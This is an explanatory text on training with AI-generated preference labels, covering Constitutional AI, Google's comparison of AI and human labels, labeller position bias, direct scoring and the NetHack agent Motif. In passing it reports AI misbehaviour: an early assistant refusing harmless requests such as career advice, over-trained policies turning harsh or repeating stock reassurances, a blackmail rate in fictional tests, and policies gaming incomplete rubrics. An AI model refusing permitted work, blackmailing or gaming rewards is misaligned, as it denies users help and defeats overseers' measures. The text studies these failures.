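One clear advantage of regression is that its scores can be interpreted on their own. A predicted 4 means a perfectly helpful answer and a 0 means a useless one, whatever the prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression models for filtering training data by quality. They recommend Bradley-Terry models for reinforcement learning, where these were slightly more accurate and only the differences between answers to the same prompt matter.

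## Constitutional AI: model labels for harmlessness

Constitutional AI, the first large use of AI preference labels for a chat assistant, was a response to a problem with human labels. Earlier in 2022, Anthropic had trained an assistant on crowdworkers' choices between responses, with separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The crowdworkers tended to prefer evasive answers to harmful requests, and the assistant learned to evade far more than harmful requests. When asked about the best career path for a woman, it apologised and said it couldn't respond. After one objectionable message, it could keep refusing for the rest of the conversation.

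In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a successor without human labels for harmlessness. They wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, and had a language model use it to compare responses. Crowdworkers still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

Constitutional AI began with a supervised stage, in which an assistant trained only to be helpful received prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. The assistant answered each prompt, then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, each time using a randomly chosen principle. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the assistant first recommended an app, then revised its answer to warn that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy. Constitutional AI then fine-tuned a language model on the revised answers. The resulting model was the starting policy for reinforcement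 learning, and it also wrote the responses that the labeller compared.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether language models could judge such responses, using 438 pairs that Anthropic researchers had written and ranked. About half the pairs were new and deliberately difficult, and in some of these an evasive answer was the worse option. Larger models judged better, and step-by-step reasoning helped them further. The trend suggested that models larger than the 52-billion-parameter one used for the main results would be competitive with a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

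### From a principle to a label

The labeller was a pretrained language model that had not been trained to follow instructions. For each comparison, it received a few worked examples, followed by a conversation, one principle, and two candidate responses marked (A) and (B) in the same format. The prompt ended with "The answer is:", so the natural continuation was one of the two letters.

Bai and colleagues used the rescaled probabilities of the two letters as a soft label. They don't report asking about each pair in both orders. But both responses came from the same model, so the better one should have appeared equally often in each position. Position bias would then have weakened the labels without favouring any particular kind of response.

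The team drew one of 16 principles at random for each comparison. Many were close variants of "choose the less harmful response". One was to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say, another to choose what Martin Luther King or Gandhi might say, and a third to choose the more "family-friendly" response. Three of the 16 included a warning against responses that sounded preachy, accusatory or condescending.

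A single principle can lead a model to make odd critiques. In one example from the supervised stage, a user asked how to steal from a grocery store. By the third revision, the assistant was advising against theft and mentioning food banks. In its fourth critique, the model objected that frank discussion of illegal activity might be too intense for young children, although nothing in the question suggested that a child was involved.

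Principles were drawn at random, so each was used for about 11,400 comparisons, and the reward model learned a blend of them. Suppose that many comparisons pair a stern condemnation with a gentle refusal. The labeller gives the stern reply a probability of 0.7 under 13 of the principles and 0.2 under the three that warn about tone. The average is 0.61, so the best-fitting reward gap still favours the stern reply, but it is 0.43, about half the 0.85 that the 13 principles alone would produce.

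Bai and colleagues found that using several principles gave a notably more robust reward model than using one for every label. Judging different pairs by different principles partly addresses the worry that a single labeller's biases affect every pair. Any bias that persists under all 16 principles still affects the reward.

The AI labels covered 182,831 comparisons, one for each baiting prompt. People wrote 42,496 of these prompts, and a language model generated the other 140,335. The team trained one reward model on the AI labels and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, using the cross-entropy loss for soft labels. AI labels made up 57% of the total. The policy then trained on about 1.28 million prompts, roughly four times the number of labeled prompts.

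### Confidence and clamping

Soft labels led to much better results than hard ones. Bai and colleagues suspected this was because the labeller's probabilities were fairly well calibrated. On the test questions, when the labeller gave an option a 70% probability, that option was better about 70% of the time.

Step-by-step reasoning removed this advantage. For this variant, the team used the assistant trained for helpfulness as the labeller, because it reasoned better in writing, and had it explain its judgement before answering. The explanation usually ended by naming the better option, so the model then gave that option a probability close to 1. That probability measured how well the answer fitted the explanation, but was a poor guide to whether the model would reach the same verdict if it wrote a second explanation.

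One remedy is to sample several explanations and average the answers. Bai and colleagues gained a little accuracy by averaging five samples on their test questions, but doing this on the training data would have multiplied the labelling work. Instead, they clamped the probabilities to a fixed range. A range of 20% to 80% improved the results slightly, and 40% to 60% improved them further. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

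The narrower limits severely restrict the reward gap. The loss for a label of 0.6 is lowest at a gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$, so no single comparison can push the gap higher. The table compares the limits with an unclamped label of 0.99. Its last column assumes two responses that start out equally likely and an illustrative KL penalty coefficient of 0.5.

| Label for the preferred response | Best-fitting gap | Size of the gradient when the scores are equal | How many times likelier the best policy makes the preferred response |
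|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (no clamp) | 4.60 | 0.49 | 9,801 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.30 | 16 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 2.25 |

The reasoning labeller's probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1, so almost every clamped label must have been 0.4 or 0.6. Such labels show which response was preferred but not how much better it was. A reply that gives instructions for a crime and one that is slightly curt would get the same label when compared with a good answer.

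On average, clamping has the same effect on the rewards as flipping 40% of hard labels at random, which would also turn a certain win into a 60% chance of winning. If the labeller prefers one kind of response in 70% of similar pairs, clamping reduces the optimal reward gap between the two kinds from 0.85 to 0.16. Unlike random flips, clamping adds no noise, because every label still gives the higher probability to the response that the labeller chose.

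The limit of 0.41 applies to each label, but rewards can differ by more than that across a set of responses. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with a label of 0.6, the best fit puts A and B about 0.27 apart and A and C about 0.54 apart. The reward model can therefore learn something about how much better one response is than another from the pattern of wins, if the data include responses of intermediate quality.

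Crowdworkers judged the policy trained on clamped labels slightly more harmless, and slightly less helpful, than the one trained on soft labels without reasoning. There was no sign that clamping made the policy neglect harmlessness, which was a risk because the helpfulness labels in the same dataset were not clamped.

Bai and colleagues describe the benefits of soft labels, clamping and multiple principles as qualitative impressions and give no scores for the alternatives. They measured the effect of adding principles only in the supervised stage, where harmlessness scores stayed about the same. They still expected more principles to produce more varied responses, which gives reinforcement learning a wider range of responses to select from.

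### What the crowdworkers preferred

To compare the models, crowdworkers chatted with two at a time and chose the better answer to each message. Anthropic collected 10,274 choices about helpfulness and 8,135 about harmlessness, covering 24 snapshots of models at different points in training. On average, each snapshot took part in about 860 helpfulness comparisons and 680 harmlessness comparisons. Anthropic converted the choices into Elo scores. As with Bradley-Terry rewards, only the differences between scores are meaningful. A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

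Among the 52-billion-parameter models, those trained with AI labels were significantly more harmless than those trained entirely on human feedback. Training the human-feedback models to be harmless made them somewhat less helpful. The models trained with AI labels were less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. The supervised stage alone didn't achieve this, since it produced a model that was more harmful than the one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

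Several things besides the source of the labels changed in this comparison, so the apparent advantage of AI labels over human ones may have other causes. The human harmlessness labels came from the earlier project, when Anthropic had simply asked workers to choose the more harmless response. An evasive reply is a safe choice under that instruction. For the new tests, Anthropic told workers that when two responses were similarly harmless, they should prefer the one that engaged with the question and explained its objections. The model trained on human labels was therefore judged under different instructions from those used to collect its labels.

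The AI labeller worked from different instructions again. Three of its principles mentioned helpfulness as well as harmlessness, and others favoured friendly or thoughtful responses to the person. The model that wrote the responses had been trained on revised answers that were rarely evasive, so the labeller had few evasive responses to choose from and could rarely have rewarded evasion even if it strongly preferred it.

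Two more differences make it hard to isolate the effect of the labels. The policies trained with AI labels started from the supervised model, while the human-feedback policies started from a plain pretrained one. The workers who judged the final models came from Surge AI, whereas Anthropic had recruited the earlier labellers mainly through Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

A separate measurement suggests that the instructions mattered a lot. In the crowdworkers' comparisons, the harmlessness score of the model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness fell during the later stages of training. Bai and colleagues suspected that the model was becoming more evasive and that the new judges were penalising this. They also scored the models with a network trained to predict people's own ratings, from 0 to 4, of how well they had baited a model into harmful replies. By this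 measure, on 64 held-out prompts with 256 responses to each, the same model became steadily less harmful.

The predicted scores are also imperfect, since workers may use the 0 to 4 scale differently, but they agree with the researchers' reading of sample replies. Bai and colleagues judged the reasoning version of their AI-labelled model to be about as harmless as the human-label models and much less evasive. If they are right, much of its lead in "harmlessness" came from declining harmful requests in a way the judges were told to prefer.

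The experiment therefore shows that AI labels can replace human harmlessness labels and produce an assistant that people prefer, but not that the language model judged harm better than crowdworkers would have with the same principles and pairs. Testing that requires changing only the labeller while keeping the task and responses fixed, as researchers at Google later did.

AI labels make it much easier to correct bad instructions. If a team finds that its labels reward evasive answers, it can rewrite the principles and run the labeller again, whereas with human labels it has to give workers new instructions and collect new comparisons. Anthropic suspected that its existing human labels rewarded evasion, but it didn't collect new ones for its human-label baseline.

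### Over-training and stock phrases

When trained for too long, some of the AI-labelled policies became overly harsh towards people who made harmful requests. Others added the same reassurance to most of their replies to such requests, telling the user that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model correctly explained that the idea is false and harmful, then told the user that they were valued and worthy and offered to listen if they wanted to talk more.

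Both habits could plausibly result from the principles. A labeller told to prefer the more ethical response may slightly favour firmer condemnation, and one told to prefer a friendly or cordial response may slightly favour reassurance. Reinforcement learning then magnifies these slight preferences, as it would a preference for longer responses. The preference for reassurance is especially easy to exploit, because a kind sentence fits at the end of almost any reply.

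Comparing responses in pairs also hides this kind of repetition. A labeller, model or human, who sees one conversation at a time may reasonably prefer the warmer reply and can't know that the same sentence appears in thousands of others. A person who read twenty of the policy's replies in a row would notice it at once. This gives some support to Bai and colleagues' own warning that a method that needs less human feedback makes it easier to deploy systems that people haven't observed closely.

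Bai and colleagues responded partly by rewriting some principles to discourage accusatory or overreactive replies, and the policy's behaviour seemed to improve. They also thought that using many principles and soft or clamped labels helped produce more varied replies. Anthropic had found it valuable to keep collecting human labels as the policy changed. The same process could be automated with AI labels, but Bai and colleagues left this for later work.

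### Anthropic's current practice

Anthropic still uses model judgements in training, but in January 2026 it replaced the earlier list of standalone principles behind them with a long explanation of the values it wants its Claude models to have and the reasons for them. Anthropic uses this constitution at various stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce training data, including example conversations, responses that fit the constitution's values and "rankings of possible responses". These rankings are the closest published counterpart to the labels of 2022, because a ranking can be split into preference pairs.

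In the 2022 experiment, each comparison came with an instruction of a sentence or two. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, and they want Claude to weigh many considerations together. They accept that this makes its behaviour somewhat less predictable and harder to evaluate. A labeller that applies this document must weigh those considerations too, so a developer who finds a bad label can no longer trace it to one short principle and rewrite that principle.

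Anthropic's argument against narrow rules also applies to stock phrases. Anthropic fears that if Claude learned to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't help the person, it could come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the user's needs. There is a similar risk when a model gives everyone the same reassurance because it once earned reward.

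Models now also learn from the constitution directly during training. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, from May 2026, describes training on documents about the constitution combined with fictional stories of AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this reduced a model's blackmail rate in fictional test scenarios from 65% to 19%. Models that were better aligned at the start of reinforcement learning also stayed better aligned throughout it. The same account describes the alignment training for the 2025 Claude 4 models as mostly standard chat data for RLHF. It doesn't explain how rewards are computed in the newer reinforcement learning, so it's unclear how much of that training depends on AI labels.

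People are still involved in the process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, lists both RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback among the company's training techniques and mentions crowdworkers who select preferred responses. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, also mentions these workers. Its short account of training gives the constitution's values as the aim but names neither technique.

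Anthropic's descriptions leave out most of the details that it published in 2022. They don't include the share of preference labels that come from models, the labeller's prompt, or how much of the constitution that prompt contains. They also don't specify whether the rankings train a separate reward model, or whether the labels are soft, hard or clamped. *Behold Mythos!*, an article about the Claude 5 models from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists their training data and methods as undisclosed. Outsiders can read the values that Anthropic wants its labeller to apply, but can't repeat the labelling or measure how often people would agree with it.

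## Google's comparison of AI and human labels

Lee and colleagues, at Google and Google DeepMind, tested whether AI labels are as good as human ones by changing little except the labeller. The Constitutional AI experiment had changed too many things at once to show this. They took pairs of responses that people had already compared, had a language model compare them again, and trained one policy on each set of labels. Human evaluators liked the two policies about equally for summaries and helpful dialogue. For harmless dialogue, they judged the policy trained on AI labels clearly safer.

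### The same pairs with two sets of labels

Stiennon and colleagues had collected the 92,000 summary pairs. The dialogue pairs came from Anthropic's work before Constitutional AI, with over 40,000 training pairs each for helpfulness and harmlessness. The AI labeller was PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model trained to follow instructions but not yet trained with reinforcement learning.

All the reward models and policies started from PaLM 2 Extra-Small (XS), a much smaller model. The baseline was the policy before reinforcement learning, which was an XS model trained to imitate Reddit users' own summaries for the summary task and one trained to follow instructions for dialogue. The reward models were trained with the cross-entropy loss on either hard human labels or soft AI labels.

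Lee and colleagues used some human labels to set up the AI labelling. For each task, they chose the prompt whose labels agreed best with human labels on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs. A language model also helped choose the final policies, including the one trained on human labels. From each training run, the researchers shortlisted four versions of the policy with high rewards, had a language model compare them with the baseline, and read a dozen examples before choosing one. This may have made the two final policies slightly more alike.

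Three people judged the policies' responses to each of about 2,000 posts or conversations. They ranked the responses without ties, but for harmlessness they marked each response separately as harmful or harmless, because many were equally safe.

### Reasoning before the verdict

For summaries, the prompt defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The labeller wrote an explanation of its choice, and the researchers then read off the probabilities of "1" and "2". They repeated this with the summaries in the opposite order, using a new explanation, and averaged the two results.

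For the two summaries of the post about the beach date, the model's first explanation might favour summary A, and the model might then give A a probability of 0.98. If the explanation written for the reversed order also favours A, the averaged label stays close to 0.98. If it favours B just as strongly, the label falls to about 0.5. Unlike the clamping that Bai and colleagues used, averaging over two orders softens only the labels for which the explanations favour different summaries.

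Asking the model to reason raised its agreement with human labels on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%, and adding detailed definitions raised it to 78.0%. For helpfulness, a short instruction plus reasoning worked best, with 69.1% agreement, compared with 67.8% without the reasoning. For harmlessness, the best prompt included two worked examples and didn't ask for reasoning. The examples raised agreement from 69.4% to 72.1%. Worked examples didn't help on the other two tasks, and using eight of them cut agreement on summaries to 69.8%. With a few thousand test pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, so most of the differences between prompts may be due to chance.

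Averaging over 16 randomly sampled explanations made the summary labels worse. Agreement with human labels fell to between 72.8% and 76.2%, and was lowest when the sampling was most random. Bai and colleagues had gained a little from averaging five samples on their own test questions. Lee and colleagues suspect that random sampling produced poorer explanations. In one example, the sampled explanation listed a diagnosis as a strength of one summary, but only the other summary mentioned it.

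### What the evaluators preferred

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, corrected for length | Helpfulness | Helpfulness, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels beat baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels beat baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels beat human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Neither task showed a statistically significant difference between AI and human labels. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline, averaging 164 characters with AI labels and 161 with human labels, against 132. To correct for this, Lee and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the evaluators' choice from the ratio of the two lengths, and used it to estimate the choice at equal lengths. The correction removes more than half of each policy's lead over the baseline in summarization. It may remove too much, since including more of the post can make a longer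 summary better.

The tie rules out a large difference between the policies but not a small one. Suppose one policy wrote the better summary for 60% of posts, and evaluators recognised the better summary 75% of the time. They would prefer that policy $0.60 \times 0.75 + 0.40 \times 0.25 = 55\%$ of the time. With 500 posts the margin of error would be 4.4 points, so this result would be barely distinguishable from a tie. Results also varied between evaluations. In a separate test, a policy trained with the same labelling prompt beat the baseline 67% of the time instead of 71%.

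On harmless dialogue, evaluators judged 88% of the responses from the policy trained on AI labels to be harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 64% for the baseline. The 12-point lead over human labels was statistically significant, and correcting for response length increased it to 13 points. But evaluators judged only whether a response was harmful, so a policy that refused every request would have scored close to 100%. Some of the lead could therefore come from more frequent refusals, and Lee and colleagues don't report how helpful these policies were.

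The researchers also tried a fourth dataset, the Stanford Human Preferences data. After they corrected for length, neither AI nor human labels produced a meaningful improvement over the baseline.

The two policies' summaries had different faults. The policy trained on human labels sometimes invented details, such as giving the writer's age as 20 when the post didn't mention it. The one trained on AI labels wrote more run-on sentences and sometimes ended with "How do I get over this?" when the writer hadn't asked that. When people scored 70 examples without knowing which policy had written them, the difference between the policies was not significant.

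### Less accurate reward models, equally good policies

The reward models trained on AI and human labels differed more in performance than the policies did. Lee and colleagues measured pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which a reward model gave the higher score to the response people preferred.

| Task | Reward model trained on human labels | Reward model trained on AI labels | Result for the policies |
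|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | Tie |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | Tie |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | AI labels better |

One reason is that the test favours human labels, because the held-out labels came from the same source as the human training labels. Different people, with their own preferences, judged the final policies.

The held-out pairs also differ from what the policy writes during training. A reward model can misjudge many responses from other models without harming a policy that never writes anything similar. Some mistakes on the policy's own outputs also matter little. If a reward model ranks two bad summaries in the wrong order but scores both far below a good one, training still moves the policy towards the good one. Pairwise accuracy counts that mistake as heavily as ranking a misleading summary above a faithful one.

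*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) develops this argument mathematically and finds that some ranking errors can help a policy learn. Its alternative measures, which weight errors by how much they harm training, usually predict the quality of the trained policy better than plain accuracy does, though the correlation is sometimes weak.

Lee and colleagues trained two summary policies that differed only in the labelling prompt. The short prompt without reasoning produced a reward model with 77.9% accuracy, and the detailed prompt with reasoning produced one with 74.2%. Evaluators nevertheless preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59% of the time, or 55% after correction for length. The labels from the detailed prompt had agreed slightly more with human labels (78.0% against 76.1%). The better policy therefore had the higher labeller agreement but the less accurate reward model, though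 two policies are too few to establish a rule.

Later experiments found the same gap on a larger scale. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), one group of eight reward models scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on the benchmark, while the policies trained against them scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The least accurate reward model in the group produced the best policy. *R-Align* (2026) tested judge models that write out their reasoning. On one benchmark, the accuracy of their verdicts correlated only weakly with the quality of the policies trained with them (0.37, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The correlation rose to 0.95 with a stricter score that also checked the reasoning. Labels based on sound reasons may therefore be more useful than equally accurate labels based on superficial clues, which could help explain why the detailed prompt succeeded.

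The small size of the policies may also have hidden a difference between the reward models. If an XS model can only learn to write moderately good summaries, either reward model may be good enough to train it to that level, but a larger policy might have benefited from the more accurate one. The summaries were also short, at around 30 words. Judging a long report or a computer program means finding errors that a 30-word summary has no room for, and the tie is weak evidence that a 2023 AI labeller could have found them.

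### Labeller size and position bias

Smaller AI labellers agreed with people less often and were more influenced by the order of the summaries. To measure the effect of order, Lee and colleagues swapped the two summaries and counted how often each model chose the same position both times.

| Labeller | Agreement with human labels | Same position chosen in both orders | Estimated agreement on the other pairs |
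|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% | 84% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% | 80% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% | 79% |

When the order of the summaries determined the label, the Large model chose the first summary 94% of the time, while the Small and XS models chose the second 91% and 99% of the time, respectively.

The last column is a rough estimate, which assumes that when a labeller chooses the same position twice, its averaged label is right half the time. For XS, the 56% of pairs where this happened contribute 28 points of its 62.7% agreement, and the other 44% contribute 34.7 points. The estimate attributes most of the gap between XS and Large to position bias, and much less to poor judgement of the summaries. It probably overstates how well XS judges summaries, because the pairs on which XS gave a stable answer were likely the easier ones.

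Results from newer models give some support to this assumption. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on questions with known answers. Their first verdicts were right on 60–69% of the pairs where the order of the responses didn't affect the verdict, but on 47–51% of the pairs where it did. A label near 0.5 is therefore about right for a pair whose winner changes with the order.

The Large model's score of 78.0% doesn't show that it judged summaries better than a person, even though it is higher than the 73–77% agreement among people in Stiennon and colleagues' project. Lee and colleagues tested the model only on summary pairs where the human labeller had been highly confident. The human figures also covered less certain choices, leaving out only pairs on which someone had no preference. Several human opinions would be a stronger comparison, because in Stiennon and colleagues' project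 a majority vote of three labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeller.

Newer models still have position bias, and its strength varies widely. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot responses containing advertisements, eight judges gave inconsistent answers in 31% of cases on average when the order of the responses changed, and the best judge did so in 24%. *BayesJudge* (2026) found almost no position bias in DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a set of summaries, but a strong preference for the second summary in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) found no clear relationship between a judge's capability and its position bias, though it compared only three judges. Developers therefore have to measure the bias of each new labeller, even a more capable one.

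The XS labeller's poor agreement with human labels affected the policy surprisingly little. Lee and colleagues trained a summary policy on its labels, and evaluators preferred that policy to the baseline 68% of the time. The rate was 71% with the Large labeller, but the difference was not significant, and after correcting for length both rates were 59%. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of pairs can recover much of the signal from labels that contain many random errors.

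Google's baseline was trained on Reddit users' summaries, and training it to imitate PaLM 2 Large's summaries instead might have matched some of Google's gains. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) first trained chat models to imitate GPT-3.5's answers, then trained them on preferences from GPT-4, a stronger model. The second step improved the models substantially, but models that simply imitated GPT-4's answers did as well or better. A stronger labeller can't explain all of Google's gains, though, because a labeller no larger than the policy produced most of the same improvement.

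### Cost, and adding AI labels to human ones

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost about \$0.06 and a human label \$0.67. The AI figure used 2023 prices for GPT-4, with an 830-token prompt and a 61-token explanation, both doubled because the model labelled each pair twice, once with the summaries in each order. The human figure used Google Cloud's rate of about \$0.11 per 50 words for a post and two summaries totalling 304 words. Labelling all 92,000 summary pairs would cost roughly \$5,500 with the model and \$62,000 with people. The estimate leaves out the cost of training human labellers and setting up either system. It also assumes ordinary labelling rates, so the gap would be wider for tasks that need a doctor or a lawyer.

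When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on human and AI labels together, the resulting policy did no better than with human labels alone. It beat the baseline 71% of the time, against 74% for human labels alone, and evaluators showed no significant preference between the two policies. The AI labels covered pairs that people had already labelled, so they added second labels but no new pairs. Because AI labels are cheaper, Lee and colleagues suggest using them to label many more pairs, or training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the improved policy's responses.

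### Tests with stronger labellers

Nobody seems to have published a full replication of Google's experiment with a 2026 model as the labeller. The closest tests differ from the original in part of their design.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of checking the labels in public preference data. Filtering the pairs with a group of strong language models raised a reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. In a second experiment, human checking raised the score by 0.4 points when people saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 when they also had search engines, AI assistants and guidance for each task. Most of the human advantage therefore came from careful checking with good tools, which could also be given to a language model. These tests measured the accuracy of reward models, so the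 policies trained with them might differ less.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compared policies trained on automatic and human labels, using Anthropic's dialogue data. The automatic labels came from a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, and the human labels were 50,000 of the originals. Four annotators preferred the policies trained on automatic labels when one training method was used, but preferred those trained on human labels when another was used. The training method can therefore determine which labels seem better. Google's experiment couldn't detect such an effect because it used only one method.

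Evidence on agreement alone is also mixed. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4's agreement with people on interface designs was 0.48 and GPT-5.5's was 0.59, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Experts' agreement with one another was 0.72. *AltRA-Test* (2026) examines whether a model can replace one member of a panel of human annotators without lowering the panel's agreement. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. On most of the datasets that compare AI-generated outputs, people agreed so little with one another that passing is weak evidence of a model's judgement.

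### Direct scoring

Google also tested direct scoring, which trains the policy without a reward model. The labelling model scores each new response during training, so the scores don't depend on responses collected beforehand.

The prompt asks for a score from 1 to 10. Lee and colleagues take the model's probability for each of the ten scores, rescale these to sum to one, and compute the weighted average

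$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid x,y).$$

If the model gives a summary a 20% chance of a 6, a 50% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of an 8, the average score is 7.1. The researchers then rescale this average to between −1 and 1, where 7.1 becomes about 0.36, and use the result as the reward.

Using a single unchanging model avoids much of the inconsistency that led Ziegler and colleagues to abandon human ratings. The weighted average can also distinguish between two summaries that would both have received a 7.

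With XS as the judge, evaluators preferred summaries from direct scoring to the baseline's 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the policy trained through a reward model on XS labels. When the two methods were compared directly, evaluators preferred direct scoring 60% of the time, or 56% after correction for length. In helpful dialogue, direct scoring beat the baseline 66% of the time, even though the judge and the starting policy were exactly the same model.

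Lee and colleagues attribute the advantage to the fresh scores and to the removal of an intermediate model that might copy the labeller imperfectly. Position bias may also have contributed. XS chose the same position in both orderings for 56% of summary pairs, a bias that can't arise when the prompt contains only one summary. The advantage might therefore be smaller with a labeller that has less position bias.

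Direct scoring needs a judgement for every response the policy writes. Google trained its summary model with eight passes through about 117,000 posts, or over 900,000 responses. A reward model must also score every response, but it can be much smaller than the labeller. Judging is now cheap enough for small experiments. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a bill of about \$12 for 50 training steps with a small Gemini model as the judge.

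Some large developers have since adopted the idea. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, describes replacing conventional reward models on tasks without checkable answers. The policy itself judges responses against written criteria, and reinforcement learning also trains it to judge better. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) similarly uses rewards from a language model that reasons before scoring.

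These newer systems usually give the judge more guidance than Google's prompt did. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical questions. When the reward was a plain score from 1 to 10, the model reached 23.9% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations graded against doctors' criteria. Giving the judge a checklist written for each question raised this to 35.9%. HealthBench also grades with checklists, which probably favours this method. The gain on multiple-choice science questions was smaller.

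A checklist can also misdirect training if it omits something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges given the checklist preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the model as it was before training. A stronger judge did not prevent this, because it was correctly applying an incomplete list.

Separate reward models are still in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, includes a Bradley-Terry reward model but reports that the model's scores were noisy and that a higher score didn't always mean a better response.

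## Motif: comparing game events in NetHack

In the cases so far, the labeller compared two answers to the same prompt. An agent playing a game makes thousands of moves, and few of them can be judged the way an answer can. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) instead had a language model compare events in NetHack, then trained an agent on a reward learned from those comparisons.

### NetHack and its messages

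NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 that draws its world in letters and symbols. The player explores one level after another, fights monsters, collects items and tries to bring back an amulet from the lowest level. The game generates a new dungeon for each attempt, and death ends the attempt, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route. Winning takes tens to hundreds of thousands of moves.

On 10–20% of screens, NetHack prints a short message such as "You kill the newt!", "The door opens." or "It's solid stone." Klissarov and colleagues used these messages as captions describing what had just happened, and gave the labeller nothing else. Labelling therefore didn't require reading the map or knowing which keys do what, but the labels couldn't reflect whether an agent that had just killed a newt was healthy or close to death.

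### From captions to a reward

The captions came from games played by an existing agent while it was learning to maximise the game score. In each of ten training runs, the team saved 100 games after every 100 million steps, up to a billion. They drew 500,000 pairs from about ten million observations.

In the first phase, Meta's chat model Llama 2 70B labelled the pairs. The model was prompted to describe the goal of NetHack, analyse both messages, and choose the first, the second or neither. The prompt also included examples of progress, such as killing monsters, collecting gold and going down stairs. The "neither" option reduces noise because the model doesn't have to guess. About 90% of queries produced a usable answer.

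In one published example, the model compared a message about an up staircase and an orcish helmet with the message "It's solid stone." It preferred the first, partly because stairs suggest a way deeper into the dungeon, although these stairs lead up. The choice is still reasonable, since a helmet is more useful than solid stone.

In the second phase, a small neural network learned a score for each message by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, with "neither" counting as half a win for each side. NetHack repeats its messages constantly, so a common message appears in many comparisons, whereas a chat answer usually appears in only one. The repetition evens out some of the labeller's random mistakes.

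In the third phase, a new agent learns to play by reinforcement learning. Its reward at each step is

$$R = \alpha_1\, r_{\text{int}} + \alpha_2\, r_{\text{game}},$$

where $r_{\text{int}}$ is the learned reward after two corrections, $r_{\text{game}}$ is the game's own reward, and the two weights set their balance. With $\alpha_2 = 0$ the agent trains on the learned reward alone. Unlike a chat policy, the NetHack agent has no competent starting point for a KL penalty to hold it to, so the reward itself has to discourage degenerate behaviour.

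### The threshold and the count

The missing zero point of Bradley-Terry scores matters more here than in chat, because NetHack games vary in length. If every message earned an extra 0.1, an agent could profit just by staying alive and triggering more messages. Klissarov and colleagues set a zero point by subtracting the average score, then divided by the standard deviation. They corrected the resulting score $r(m)$ of a message $m$ as follows:

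$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \mathbb{1}[\,r(m) \ge \epsilon\,]\cdot\frac{r(m)}{N(m)^{3}}.$$

The first factor is 1 if the score reaches the threshold $\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise. $N(m)$ is the number of times the message has appeared so far in the current game.

The threshold is the median score, so messages in the lower half earn no reward. This is meant to keep noise in an imperfect model's labels out of the agent's training, but it also discards some useful information. One of the lowest-scoring messages is about kicking the player's own kitten, and the threshold gives it the same zero as a dull message.

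Dividing by the cube of the count stops the agent from repeating one rewarding event forever. A message gives an eighth of its score as reward the second time it appears, a twenty-seventh the third time and a thousandth the tenth. Even endless repetition would give a total of only about 1.2 times the first reward. Messages are counted by exact wording, so killing a newt and killing a gecko each give full reward once.

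Agents performed similarly across a wide range of thresholds and exponents, but the method failed without the count. The labeller favoured interacting with armour and weapons, which makes sense for a human player, but the agent had no action for using them and got stuck in endless loops trying to interact with them.

The count also limits the damage from bad labels. Klissarov and colleagues noticed a general preference for longer messages, and "It's a wall." is among the highest-scoring messages for no obvious reason. An agent can still earn a reward by walking into a wall, but doing it again earns little.

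### Why reward an open door?

"The door opens." also scores highly, and here the labeller's general knowledge helps. The game gives no points for opening a door, so an agent trained on the score must open doors by accident, find gold or monsters behind them, and then work out that opening the door contributed to the reward. Working out which earlier action led to a later reward is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as the delay grows. If an agent discounts future rewards by 1% per step, gold found 300 steps after opening a door adds only about 5% of its value to the decision to open it.

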